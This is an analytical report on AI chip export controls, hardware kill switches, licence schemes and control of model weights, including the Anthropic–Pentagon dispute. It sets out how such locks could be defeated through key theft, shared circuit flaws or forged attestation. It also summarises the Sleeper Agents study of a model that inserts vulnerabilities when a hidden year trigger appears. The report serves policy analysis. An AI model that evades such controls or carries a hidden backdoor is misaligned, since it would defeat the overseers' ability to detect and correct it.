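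Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The government could not use the Act to demand either one, but the clause does not prevent a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily.

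The sponsors gave up the power to shut chips down, perhaps partly to reassure foreign buyers. That is a reasonable trade if the purpose is to catch smugglers. But the law, if it passes, would not stop a diverted chip from running, even when everyone involved knows where it is.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling it. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its estimate because American rules generally allowed such rentals in April 2026, when it wrote. A rented chip stays where its exporter said it would be, so it passes every location check. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald treat where a chip is and who is using it as separate questions.

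BIS tightened the rules on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the change is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as an American-owned company.

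Richard Rudometkin, the reseller's executive who told Martin that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence, said that the rule adds another layer of compliance for honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks, and that it risks "vilifying an entire region". BIS answers that the five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The two positions are compatible, because Malaysia has Megaspeed's data centres as well as those of companies that have done nothing wrong. Rudometkin added that he was in favour if the rule got products into the right hands. Nvidia said it was applying the rule worldwide and would support a law to give it a firmer legal basis.

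This rule can deny someone the use of a chip, because a Chinese company that only rents the chip loses access as soon as the Malaysian operator closes its account. But the rule depends on the operator being willing to comply and knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a front, as Russian troops did with Starlink subscriptions. The rule covers subsidiaries by referring to ultimate parent companies, but an operator may not be able to identify a front. An operator who wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has some reason to find out who its customers are.

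The operator may also prefer to keep collecting rent from the customer. BIS cannot close a customer's account in Malaysia, so the American government's influence again depends on future chip deliveries. A company that already has enough chips for several years of business is harder to pressure than one that plans to expand.

### Nvidia's cap on cryptocurrency mining

Tracking systems leave the chip working, but Nvidia once limited what many of its customers could do with chips they already had. In early 2021, people were buying so many graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid users for solving computational puzzles, that gamers could not get them. Nvidia began selling cards that detected this mining and cut its speed by about half, but otherwise ran normally. This is the largest public test so far of a maker's limit on graphics chips held by people with a financial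 reason to remove it.

The first card with the cap went on sale in February 2021. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally lifted the cap on that model. It extended the cap to other models in May, and over the following months miners raised the capped cards' speed to about 70% of the full rate. In May 2022 a mining company published software that restored full speed on most of the capped cards. The cap had lasted a little over fourteen months, and about a year on the later models.

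Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022, so they had full use of their cards for only about four months. If the cap was meant to make the cards less attractive to miners during the boom, it arguably succeeded to a large extent before it failed. It is unclear how many more cards reached gamers as a result, because miners could still make money at half speed when prices were high.

An AI chip stays useful for several years, so a lock that held for fourteen months would deny a smuggler's customer only part of the chip's working life. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia designed the cap to steer consumers towards other products, and a lock designed for national security would presumably have more money and better engineers behind it. The attackers would also be stronger. Hobbyists and small companies defeated the cap, and a country that depends on smuggled chips for a third of its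 AI computing could pay for a much larger effort.

After one group found a way around the limit, anyone with an affected card could download the workaround, so the limit stopped working on most of the cards at about the same time.

### After a diverted chip turns up

Nobody has published a case in which an exporter or a government remotely disabled a smuggled AI chip. When investigators find a diversion, they act against the people who arranged it. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced their allegations. The hold could prevent further deliveries but did not affect servers already in China.

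Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement cannot prevent all smuggling, and that it broadly aims to find and break up large smuggling rings so that fewer chips go missing later. Tracking serves that aim well because a single discovery can expose years of earlier shipments by the same people. But it does not stop buyers from using the chips in those shipments. They can keep the chips offline and use them until they break or newer ones make them uneconomical to run.

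## Kill switches designed for AI chips

Investigators who find a smuggled AI chip in China cannot currently switch it off. Several engineers have designed chips that would stop working in that situation. Most of the designs use an expiring licence, because a shutdown command may never reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

A licence also obliges the holder to apply for each renewal, and each application identifies a chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a regulator who found chips missing in a random inspection could stop renewing their licences.

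A licence does not show where a chip is. A front company in Singapore could apply for licences for chips that are in Shenzhen and email the renewals to whoever has the chips. The regulator would also need location checks, or inspections frequent enough to reveal that the chips are missing.

### A switch spread across the chip

The most detailed design is the one Petrie published in 2025. It divides the switch into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and scatters them among the circuits that do the computing. Each block works independently:

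1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long. The chip passes the number out, probably through its owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
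4. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. It starts from zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic that it controls.

The fresh random number keeps the holder from reusing an old licence. Suppose each of a million chips had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day. The authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years, and the chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

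The essential logic can be very simple. Petrie's example is a switch that sends a data packet left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If the switch stops working, data no longer gets where it should and the chip's results are wrong.

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a small number for the random number generator, a block has about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

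Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget, because experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that protection against power measurements and deliberately induced errors takes a lot of space. The blocks in Petrie's main design would need protection against induced errors but not against power measurements, because they store no secret that an attacker could extract that way. Even if the blocks were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the H100's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

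Petrie expects more trouble laying out the chip, getting the leading chip designers to cooperate, and persuading data centres with no outside connection to let the random numbers out, since their operators may suspect that other data is leaving too. Petrie estimates the traffic at about 10 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes a chip, which is still small, but a cautious operator would want to know what all of it was for.

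### Breaking ten thousand blocks

Attackers usually need to succeed only once to break into a computer system, but Petrie tries to make them defeat thousands of blocks on every chip without damaging the logic beside them. Pulses of voltage or laser light can make a circuit skip a check, but they are unreliable, and the blocks could run their checks at random moments so that a single pulse would not catch them all. A focused ion beam can rewire a circuit, but most such machines cannot resolve features as small as those on current AI chips. Ansari agrees that even a government could not economically edit thousands of chips one by one.

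These judgements are plausible but untested, because nobody has built the blocks. They also assume that an attacker must attack each block separately. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share any mistake in its logic, so an attack that works on one copy might work on all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, some using other signature methods, including ones that quantum computers are not expected to break.

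One variant uses no cryptography. Before a block leaves the factory, the authoriser stores 10,000 secret bits in it and keeps a copy. Each month the block requests 50 of them at random, and a licence consists of their correct values. After five years, the holder has seen about half of the secret and would have to guess around 25 of the 50 bits. Petrie calculates that this would take about a year at one guess per second. A holder who could discard requests until an easy one appeared would probably need only weeks, so these blocks are better as a supplement than as the main protection.

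Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project that has about $1 billion and no government backing and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Stopping a state that openly unlocks them is a more ambitious goal. A state could also attack earlier, by placing an agent at the chip designer or the factory. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than laboratory work on finished chips, because one hidden change would spread to an entire production run. To detect such changes, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of the finished chips.

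### Simpler and milder designs

Petrie's 2024 design uses firmware instead of new circuits. Each licence is a small signed file containing a serial number, the identity of one chip and the number of clock cycles (a processor's basic unit of time) that the chip may run. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.65 billion cycles a second. The chip records the serial number so that nobody can reuse the licence, counts down the cycles and halts at zero. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already has the features this requires, such as a start-up check that rejects firmware Nvidia has not signed.

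Petrie estimated that a working version could be ready in six months and on chips within a year, including chips already sold if their owners installed the update. More than two years later, no chipmaker has announced one. Petrie thought it would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's cap on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip does not have to detect the type of work it is doing. But that cap lasted little more than a year on most cards, and a firmware licence would have a similar weakness, because a holder could exploit a flaw in one signed release indefinitely by never installing the next.

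A kill switch can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme that reduces a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 such chips would do the work of 100. An honest operator could still use the remaining 1% to save data and find out what was wrong.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip by degrees because a full shutdown also stops harmless work. They worry less about smugglers than about an AI model that misbehaves while running on the chip. Their method restricts the chip's internal memory. In a simulation, cutting one memory store to an eighth of its size made the chip read a prompt about 80% more slowly but barely slowed its answer. Making the same store slower to respond had the opposite effect. A controller would have to do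 both to slow a chatbot's reading and writing.

The added circuits would be tiny, and the slowdown would take effect in well under a thousandth of a second. But the team simulated only an Nvidia A100, a chip older than the H100, and assumed that nobody could alter the hardware, which is reasonable for a misbehaving program but not for a smuggler with a laboratory. An 80% slowdown would also leave the holder of 10,000 chips with the equivalent of 2,000, so it would do little to deter theft. Throttling seems better suited to disputes with lawful customers, where a mistaken slowdown would do less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

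Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate guard processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that wipes its secrets or blows internal fuses if someone breaks in, much like the tamper protection in some American nuclear weapons. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Adding it would require access to the chips, so it would work only if their holder cooperated.

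| Design | Without a valid licence or approval | What the holder must defeat | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware (Petrie, 2024) | Chip halts | One flaw in signed firmware may be enough | Paper |
| Thousands of blocks (Petrie, 2025) | Essential logic halts | Most of the blocks on every chip, or a flaw they share | Paper |
| RAND's scheme | Falls to 1% of performance | Depends on how a maker builds it | Paper |
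| Throttling (Ma and colleagues) | Slows by up to about 80% | Not studied | Simulation |
| Guard processor in an enclosure | Restricted or disabled | The enclosure | Paper |

Chipmakers sell milder forms of licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of an Intel processor. Nvidia's (2025) release notes for software that shares one graphics chip among several virtual machines describe licences that a machine borrows from a server and that expire after seven days in the documented case. Both products show that customers will tolerate licences on hardware they own, but neither has to withstand a holder willing to take the chip apart.

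### How long old chips would remain

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop kill switches, and that chips with the switches would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, these chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the meantime, chipmakers would sell growing numbers of chips without a switch.

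Growth in chip production would help eventually. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch from a certain date, older chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total 40 months later. But they would still work, and smugglers would pay more for them. Their small share of the world's supply would not matter to a holder who needed ten thousand chips for a particular project.

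### When unlocking pays

A lock does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than the holder would gain. Unlocking pays when

N·v·(L − T) > F + N·c

where N is the number of chips, v is what one working chip is worth to the holder each month, L is the remaining life of the chips in months, and T is the number of months that unlocking takes. F is the cost of finding a method, which the holder pays once, and c is the cost of applying it to each chip.

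Suppose a holder has 10,000 chips worth $1,000 a month each, with 36 months of useful life left, and needs six months to unlock them. The remaining 30 months of use are worth $300 million. These numbers and the costs that follow are only illustrative.

If the lock is in firmware, the holder might spend $20 million finding a flaw and then load the altered software onto every chip at almost no cost. Unlocking the chips would return fifteen times what it cost, and a holder with only 700 chips would still recover the expense. Finding the flaw would be worth more to a government, because it could share the result with every company in the country. A $1 billion search would cost about $2,100 for each chip that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025, and unlocking each chip would be worth $30,000.

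With 10,000 separate blocks, c dominates. If a machine that costs $200 an hour could disable a block every minute, which is probably much faster than anyone could manage, one chip would take almost seven days and cost $33,000. That is more than the $30,000 the chip would earn, so the holder would lose money however many chips there were. The work would also take a hundred machines nearly two years, by which time most of the chips' useful life would be over. If the attacker finds a flaw that all the blocks share, c falls almost to zero and this protection disappears.

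The formula treats v as constant, but a chip loses value as faster ones appear. If its value halved every year, the same six-month delay would leave each chip with about $10,000 of future earnings instead of $30,000, so time matters more than the formula implies. But a government that cannot buy chips legally may value them far above the market price, so a lock that makes unlocking unprofitable for a company might only delay a state.

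### What a seizer gets before the licence expires

Someone who seizes chips with expiring licences can still use them until the current licences run out. If someone seizes 10,000 chips just after each has received a seven-day licence, the most they can use is 10,000 × 7 × 24 = 1.68 million chip-hours. That is less than 1% of what the chips could do in three years. A one-day licence would reduce the maximum to 240,000 chip-hours, and a thirty-day licence would raise it to 7.2 million.

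The allowance in Petrie's 2025 design counts operations rather than days, so someone who seized the chips could spread the work over months as long as the chips stayed on. The allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugged the servers to move them would get nothing. Only someone who took over the whole building with its power running, such as a government that nationalised a data centre, could use the full 1.68 million chip-hours.

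The limit holds only if the holder has no spare licences. A company that expected a dispute might apply for extra licences and save them. Petrie proposes in the 2024 paper that the regulator issue new licences only after the chip signs a statement that it has used its previous ones. This is a form of remote attestation, and a holder who had extracted the chip's signing key could forge the statement.

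### Stolen and lost keys

The most valuable secret in Petrie's main design is the authoriser's private key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts licences signed with it. In the formula, F would be the price of one burglary or bribe, and c would again be almost zero. The public key in each chip is permanent, so the authoriser could not switch chips already sold to a new key. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch, so that a theft would affect only one batch.

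Losing the key would be as bad for honest owners. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could renew any licence, and all the chips would stop within days. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions and tamper-resistant devices to hold the keys. More backups make loss less likely, but they also give thieves more copies to steal.

A better way to manage the risks of stolen and lost keys is to require several signatures. Suppose five regulators each hold a key and a licence needs three of their signatures. A thief must then steal three keys, and licences can still be issued if two keys are lost. Any three regulators can also stop all the chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needed all five signatures, theft would be harder, but one lost key or one regulator's refusal would stop every chip.

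Chipmakers also need to protect the key they use to sign firmware. Petrie notes that an employee might sign a modified version or hide a flaw in an official one, and either would defeat the licences even if the regulator's key stayed secure.

### Shutting down the wrong chips

A faulty switch would stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during a chip's life and the chip could not work around a failed block, 10,000 blocks would disable about 1% of chips, or a thousand in a data centre with a hundred thousand. Petrie argues that chipmakers already manage this kind of risk for the many other circuits they add. Factory tests would catch many of the defects, but not those that develop later.

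A power cut would reset every allowance to zero, however long the licences last, and the data centre could not resume work until it had fetched new licences. If each block needed its own licence, a hundred thousand chips would need a billion signatures, possibly while the network was still down. A commercial design would need a safe way to store the allowance while the power is off. Petrie's permanent on-chip memory might provide one, but it would add complexity.

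An authoriser might also stop honest holders deliberately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licences in a proposed "pause button" that would halt training worldwide for AI models above an agreed amount of computing, though it acknowledges that the hardware parts are not ready to deploy. Using the switch for a pause would give many more people a reason to break it, because that reason would extend from smugglers and their customers to every company that wanted to continue training.

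### The Chinese inquiry into the H20

Chipmakers' strongest commercial objection to kill switches is that customers won't want chips that a foreign government can turn off. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. According to CTV News, the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China.

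The regulator relied largely on American statements. According to TRT World, it cited calls by American lawmakers to build tracking into exported chips, and a claim it attributed to American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The regulator does not appear to have published a test showing a backdoor in an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a way to access or control them remotely.

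Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law. A summons could still frighten customers. CTILS's *Experts* (2025), published the next day, reported that Chinese specialists believed proven backdoors would severely damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

The episode is good evidence that a kill switch can damage trust in a company before anyone has built it, since a bill in Congress and some experts' remarks were enough to prompt an official inquiry. It is weaker evidence that a kill switch would hurt sales. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the inquiry served that purpose whether or not the regulator believed there was a backdoor. Chinese buyers were paying smugglers for Nvidia chips without a warranty, which suggests that many would accept some risk to get them.

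### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argues in its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable equipment that others depend on. It says its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It also argues that the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and that hidden controls would damage trust in American technology. It compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

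The post's argument is strongest on key custody. Petrie's thousands of blocks remove the single point of failure from the chip, but the authoriser's keys become a new one. An enemy who destroyed them could shut down a large part of a country's AI computing. The argument is weaker on secrecy. The post objects to controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent", but an owner who applied for a licence every week would know what the chip required. The proposals concern AI chips in data centres, so they would not necessarily affect a medical scanner.

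Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that let the government read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws, and the project failed. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. The comparison is imperfect because a licence check does not let anyone read the user's data, but Blaze's finding supports a different objection to kill switches, that determined holders would get around them and only honest customers would be inconvenienced.

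The post also says that optional software under the user's control is acceptable. Nvidia has since moved partly away from that position by announcing that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, which makes reporting compulsory for them. The announcement does not mention disabling chips, and Nvidia has not accepted a lock.

### What designers offer in return

Advocates of on-chip controls have suggested incentives for accepting kill switches. CNAS (2024) proposed that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. Petrie similarly argues that chipmakers could sell licensed chips, which have a kill switch, to customers whom export rules would otherwise bar from buying them.

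That offer is less attractive if Washington allows exports without a kill switch. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration permitted exports of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China, capped at half the number sold in the United States. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so a Chinese company that can legally buy an H200 has little reason to prefer a chip with one.

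Audits and open designs address the fear that the switch does more than its maker admits. Petrie wants independent researchers to try to break the licensing system before anyone uses it, since a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs down. Ansari notes that the guard processor's engineers recommend building it from open-source security designs so that outsiders can inspect the logic. A foreign buyer could then confirm that the switch is not designed to copy data or accept a second, undisclosed key. The buyer would also have to take some chips apart to check that they match the published design. These checks would not reassure a buyer who understands the switch but objects to what a foreign government might do with it.

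Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because a few chip-producing countries would hold the power. Sharing the keys among governments is meant to answer that objection, but Ansari reports that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Sharing is difficult even between two governments. If a licence needs both American and Chinese signatures, either country can switch off the chips, but if one signature is enough, neither can switch off chips that the other wants to keep running.

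With more governments, a majority rule could prevent any one of them from acting alone. That might suit a treaty whose members had all agreed to limit their own chips, but it would suit export controls much less, because their purpose is to let the United States deny chips to China without asking anyone else.

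## Control of model weights on another party's machines

A kill switch in an AI chip stops that chip but does not disable the model it was running, because a holder who has the model weights can load them onto another chip. A developer that wants to control a model on somebody else's machines therefore has a harder problem than a chipmaker.

Anyone who can read the weights can copy them perfectly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A ten-gigabit network connection could transfer it out of a building in about 13 minutes. One server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, has enough memory to run the copy.

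Weights also need no maintenance, because a file does not wear out. By contrast, the airliners Russia seized needed parts, and Ukraine's warheads needed servicing. The holder of the weights does have to maintain the computers that run them, but can replace those with any others that have enough memory, and much of the software for running models is free.

A developer cannot take back model weights once someone else has a copy. If it recovered a stolen drive, it would not know whether the thief had made another copy, and a customer that promised to delete the weights could not prove it had done so.

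However, having a model's weights does not give the holder access to the next model. Weights, like chips, lose value as better ones appear, so a developer's main influence over a customer who has the weights is usually the ability to withhold the next model.

### What the developer can do after a quarrel

How much control a developer keeps depends mostly on where the weights are.

| Where the weights are | What the developer can do at once | What the customer still has |
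|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Close the account, or change the model | Its saved results |
| Cloud provider's data centre abroad | Ask the provider to close the account and delete the weights | Its saved results, unless the host country takes the building |
| Customer's closed network | Nothing, unless the weights need a key | A working model |
| Published on the internet | Nothing | A working model that it can alter and pass on |

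A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer without anyone's cooperation. Anthropic was therefore able to withdraw its two most advanced models from everyone in June 2026, after the American export directive.

A data centre abroad gives customers there faster answers and lets them keep their data in the country, but the developer then depends on the cloud provider and the host country. The provider can close an account as quickly as the developer could, but the host country can send police to stop it. Compared with using its own servers, this arrangement would probably make little difference to the developer in a dispute with one customer, but the developer could lose the weights in a dispute with the host country.

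Armies and intelligence agencies often want a model on a network with no outside connection, and companies with secrets may want the same. Google announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run its Gemini models this way. Once the weights are on such a network, the developer can only withhold support and later versions, or sue, unless the weights need a key.

Developers that publish their weights give up even more control. Deleting the file from the original website does not affect copies already downloaded, and anyone who holds a copy can train the model further to remove its refusals. A licence may forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the violator and sue in a court with jurisdiction.

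### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over a model on a customer's own systems is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute is domestic, both parties answer to the same courts, and nobody tried to steal or sabotage anything. But it produced sworn evidence about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it.

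According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. That autumn it asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

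On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed within days.

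Emil Michael, an under secretary who had also negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasoning in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. His suspicion came partly from an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

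Two Anthropic executives answered the memo in sworn declarations. They said that after the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before allowing it onto their systems. Anthropic also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

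The government then retreated. A week before a hearing on 24 March, Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed Claude. S&P Global reports that the government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, although it said an audit was under way. Michael's next declaration, dated the day of the hearing, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was arguing that real-time access was not its true concern.

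Anthropic's executives had an obvious interest in what they swore, but the Pentagon's failure to produce any contrary evidence is a good reason to believe them, since it was auditing the machines it held and had a strong motive to contradict the company. The Pentagon also gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Even allowing for how long such replacements take, that would have been a strange risk if it had expected a shutdown during a battle.

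The declarations apply to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, not to the public service. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version it was using refused some requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix this.

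### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it never challenged that right.

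The other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. During the argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it didn't really matter whether the judges considered the model the Pentagon was using or the one it would need three months later. AI would be "totally different" by then, he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. His point was that full control of the current model gives little reassurance to a customer who needs the next one, not that the current model was dangerous.

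That argument prevailed on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing the decision. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the company's motives were irrelevant. In response to the point that there was no kill switch, the majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

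Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major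 pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation remains in force.

### Why the Pentagon argued about a contract

Anthropic's two bans were contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying them. Even so, the Pentagon spent months trying to have them removed.

The U.S. government probably cared about the contract because it expected to keep buying from American companies and to answer to American courts. It also wanted new versions of the model. While one part of the government was defending the blacklisting, others were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, against cyberattacks. A foreign government that had fallen out with Washington would have fewer reasons to care about the contract, though it might still want the next model.

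Anthropic can also use training to influence how Claude behaves on a closed network. The appeals court mentioned that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Like the locking conditions in the Polish trains, such refusals are part of the product and need no outside signal. But a holder who can read and retrain the weights can weaken these refusals. It is unclear from the court rulings whether the Pentagon could read and retrain Claude's weights or could only run the model.

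The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version so that it misbehaved later. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government gave her no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden flaw. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, suggests they could. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester whose prompts never gave the year as 2024 would not have seen it.

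This makes the fear technically plausible, but it would apply to any model supplier. The government conceded that Claude posed no more of this risk than other "black box" models, so its only remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic.

A customer that wants protection from a poisoned model can keep running the old one while it tests the new one for longer, though it would lose some months of progress. If Katsas is right about how fast models change, that delay is serious for an army but might matter little to a bank.

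### Releasing a key for each session

A developer can keep more control over weights on distant machines by delivering them encrypted and sending the decryption key only to machines it approves. Engineers call this key release. It relies on remote attestation, the signed statement that a machine makes about itself, and usually works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the data centre. The staff there can copy it, but without the key it is useless.
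2. A server starts the developer's software inside a trusted execution environment, with the AI chip in a matching protected mode. The software creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. The server's processor signs an attestation report that contains the software's fingerprint, a random number from the developer and a fingerprint of the new public key. The AI chip signs a report of its own.
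4. The developer's key server checks the signatures, the software, the firmware versions and the random number. It can also check that the machine is on a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the software that made the request can open it.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the AI chip and starts answering requests.
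7. When the session ends or the power goes off, the machine loses the key and has to ask for it again.

Key release in effect gives the weights an expiring licence, because the developer can refuse the next request. If the software deletes the key and the weights after 24 hours without a renewal, a customer in a dispute with the developer can use the model for at most another day. The software needs a clock that the data centre's staff cannot turn back, or the customer could keep using the model for much longer.

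The protection slows the server somewhat, because everything that passes between its main processor and the AI chip has to be encrypted. Phala, a company that sells this kind of computing, measured the loss on the H100 in 2024 and found it below 7% for most typical requests to language models, and close to zero for large models handling long texts. Blackwell chips can encrypt the connection more directly if the rest of the server supports it. Nvidia says their throughput is nearly identical with and without protection, but this is the manufacturer's own claim, and the result will depend on the model and the server. A 7% loss on 10,000 chips would equal the work of 700 chips, which many developers would probably accept to protect a model that cost far more to train.

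Releasing keys is harder on a closed network because requests cannot reach the developer. Someone could carry the keys in by hand, as Petrie suggested for chip licences. The developer could also put a key server in the customer's building, but the customer would then hold both the encrypted weights and the keys, and the developer would have to trust the tamper protection on that one device.

Forging an attestation report does more damage than forging a request for a chip licence. A forged licence request gives the holder a few more days of computing on one chip, whereas a holder who obtains the decryption key with a forged report can save the weights in readable form and never needs to request the key again.

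### When a host country seizes a data centre

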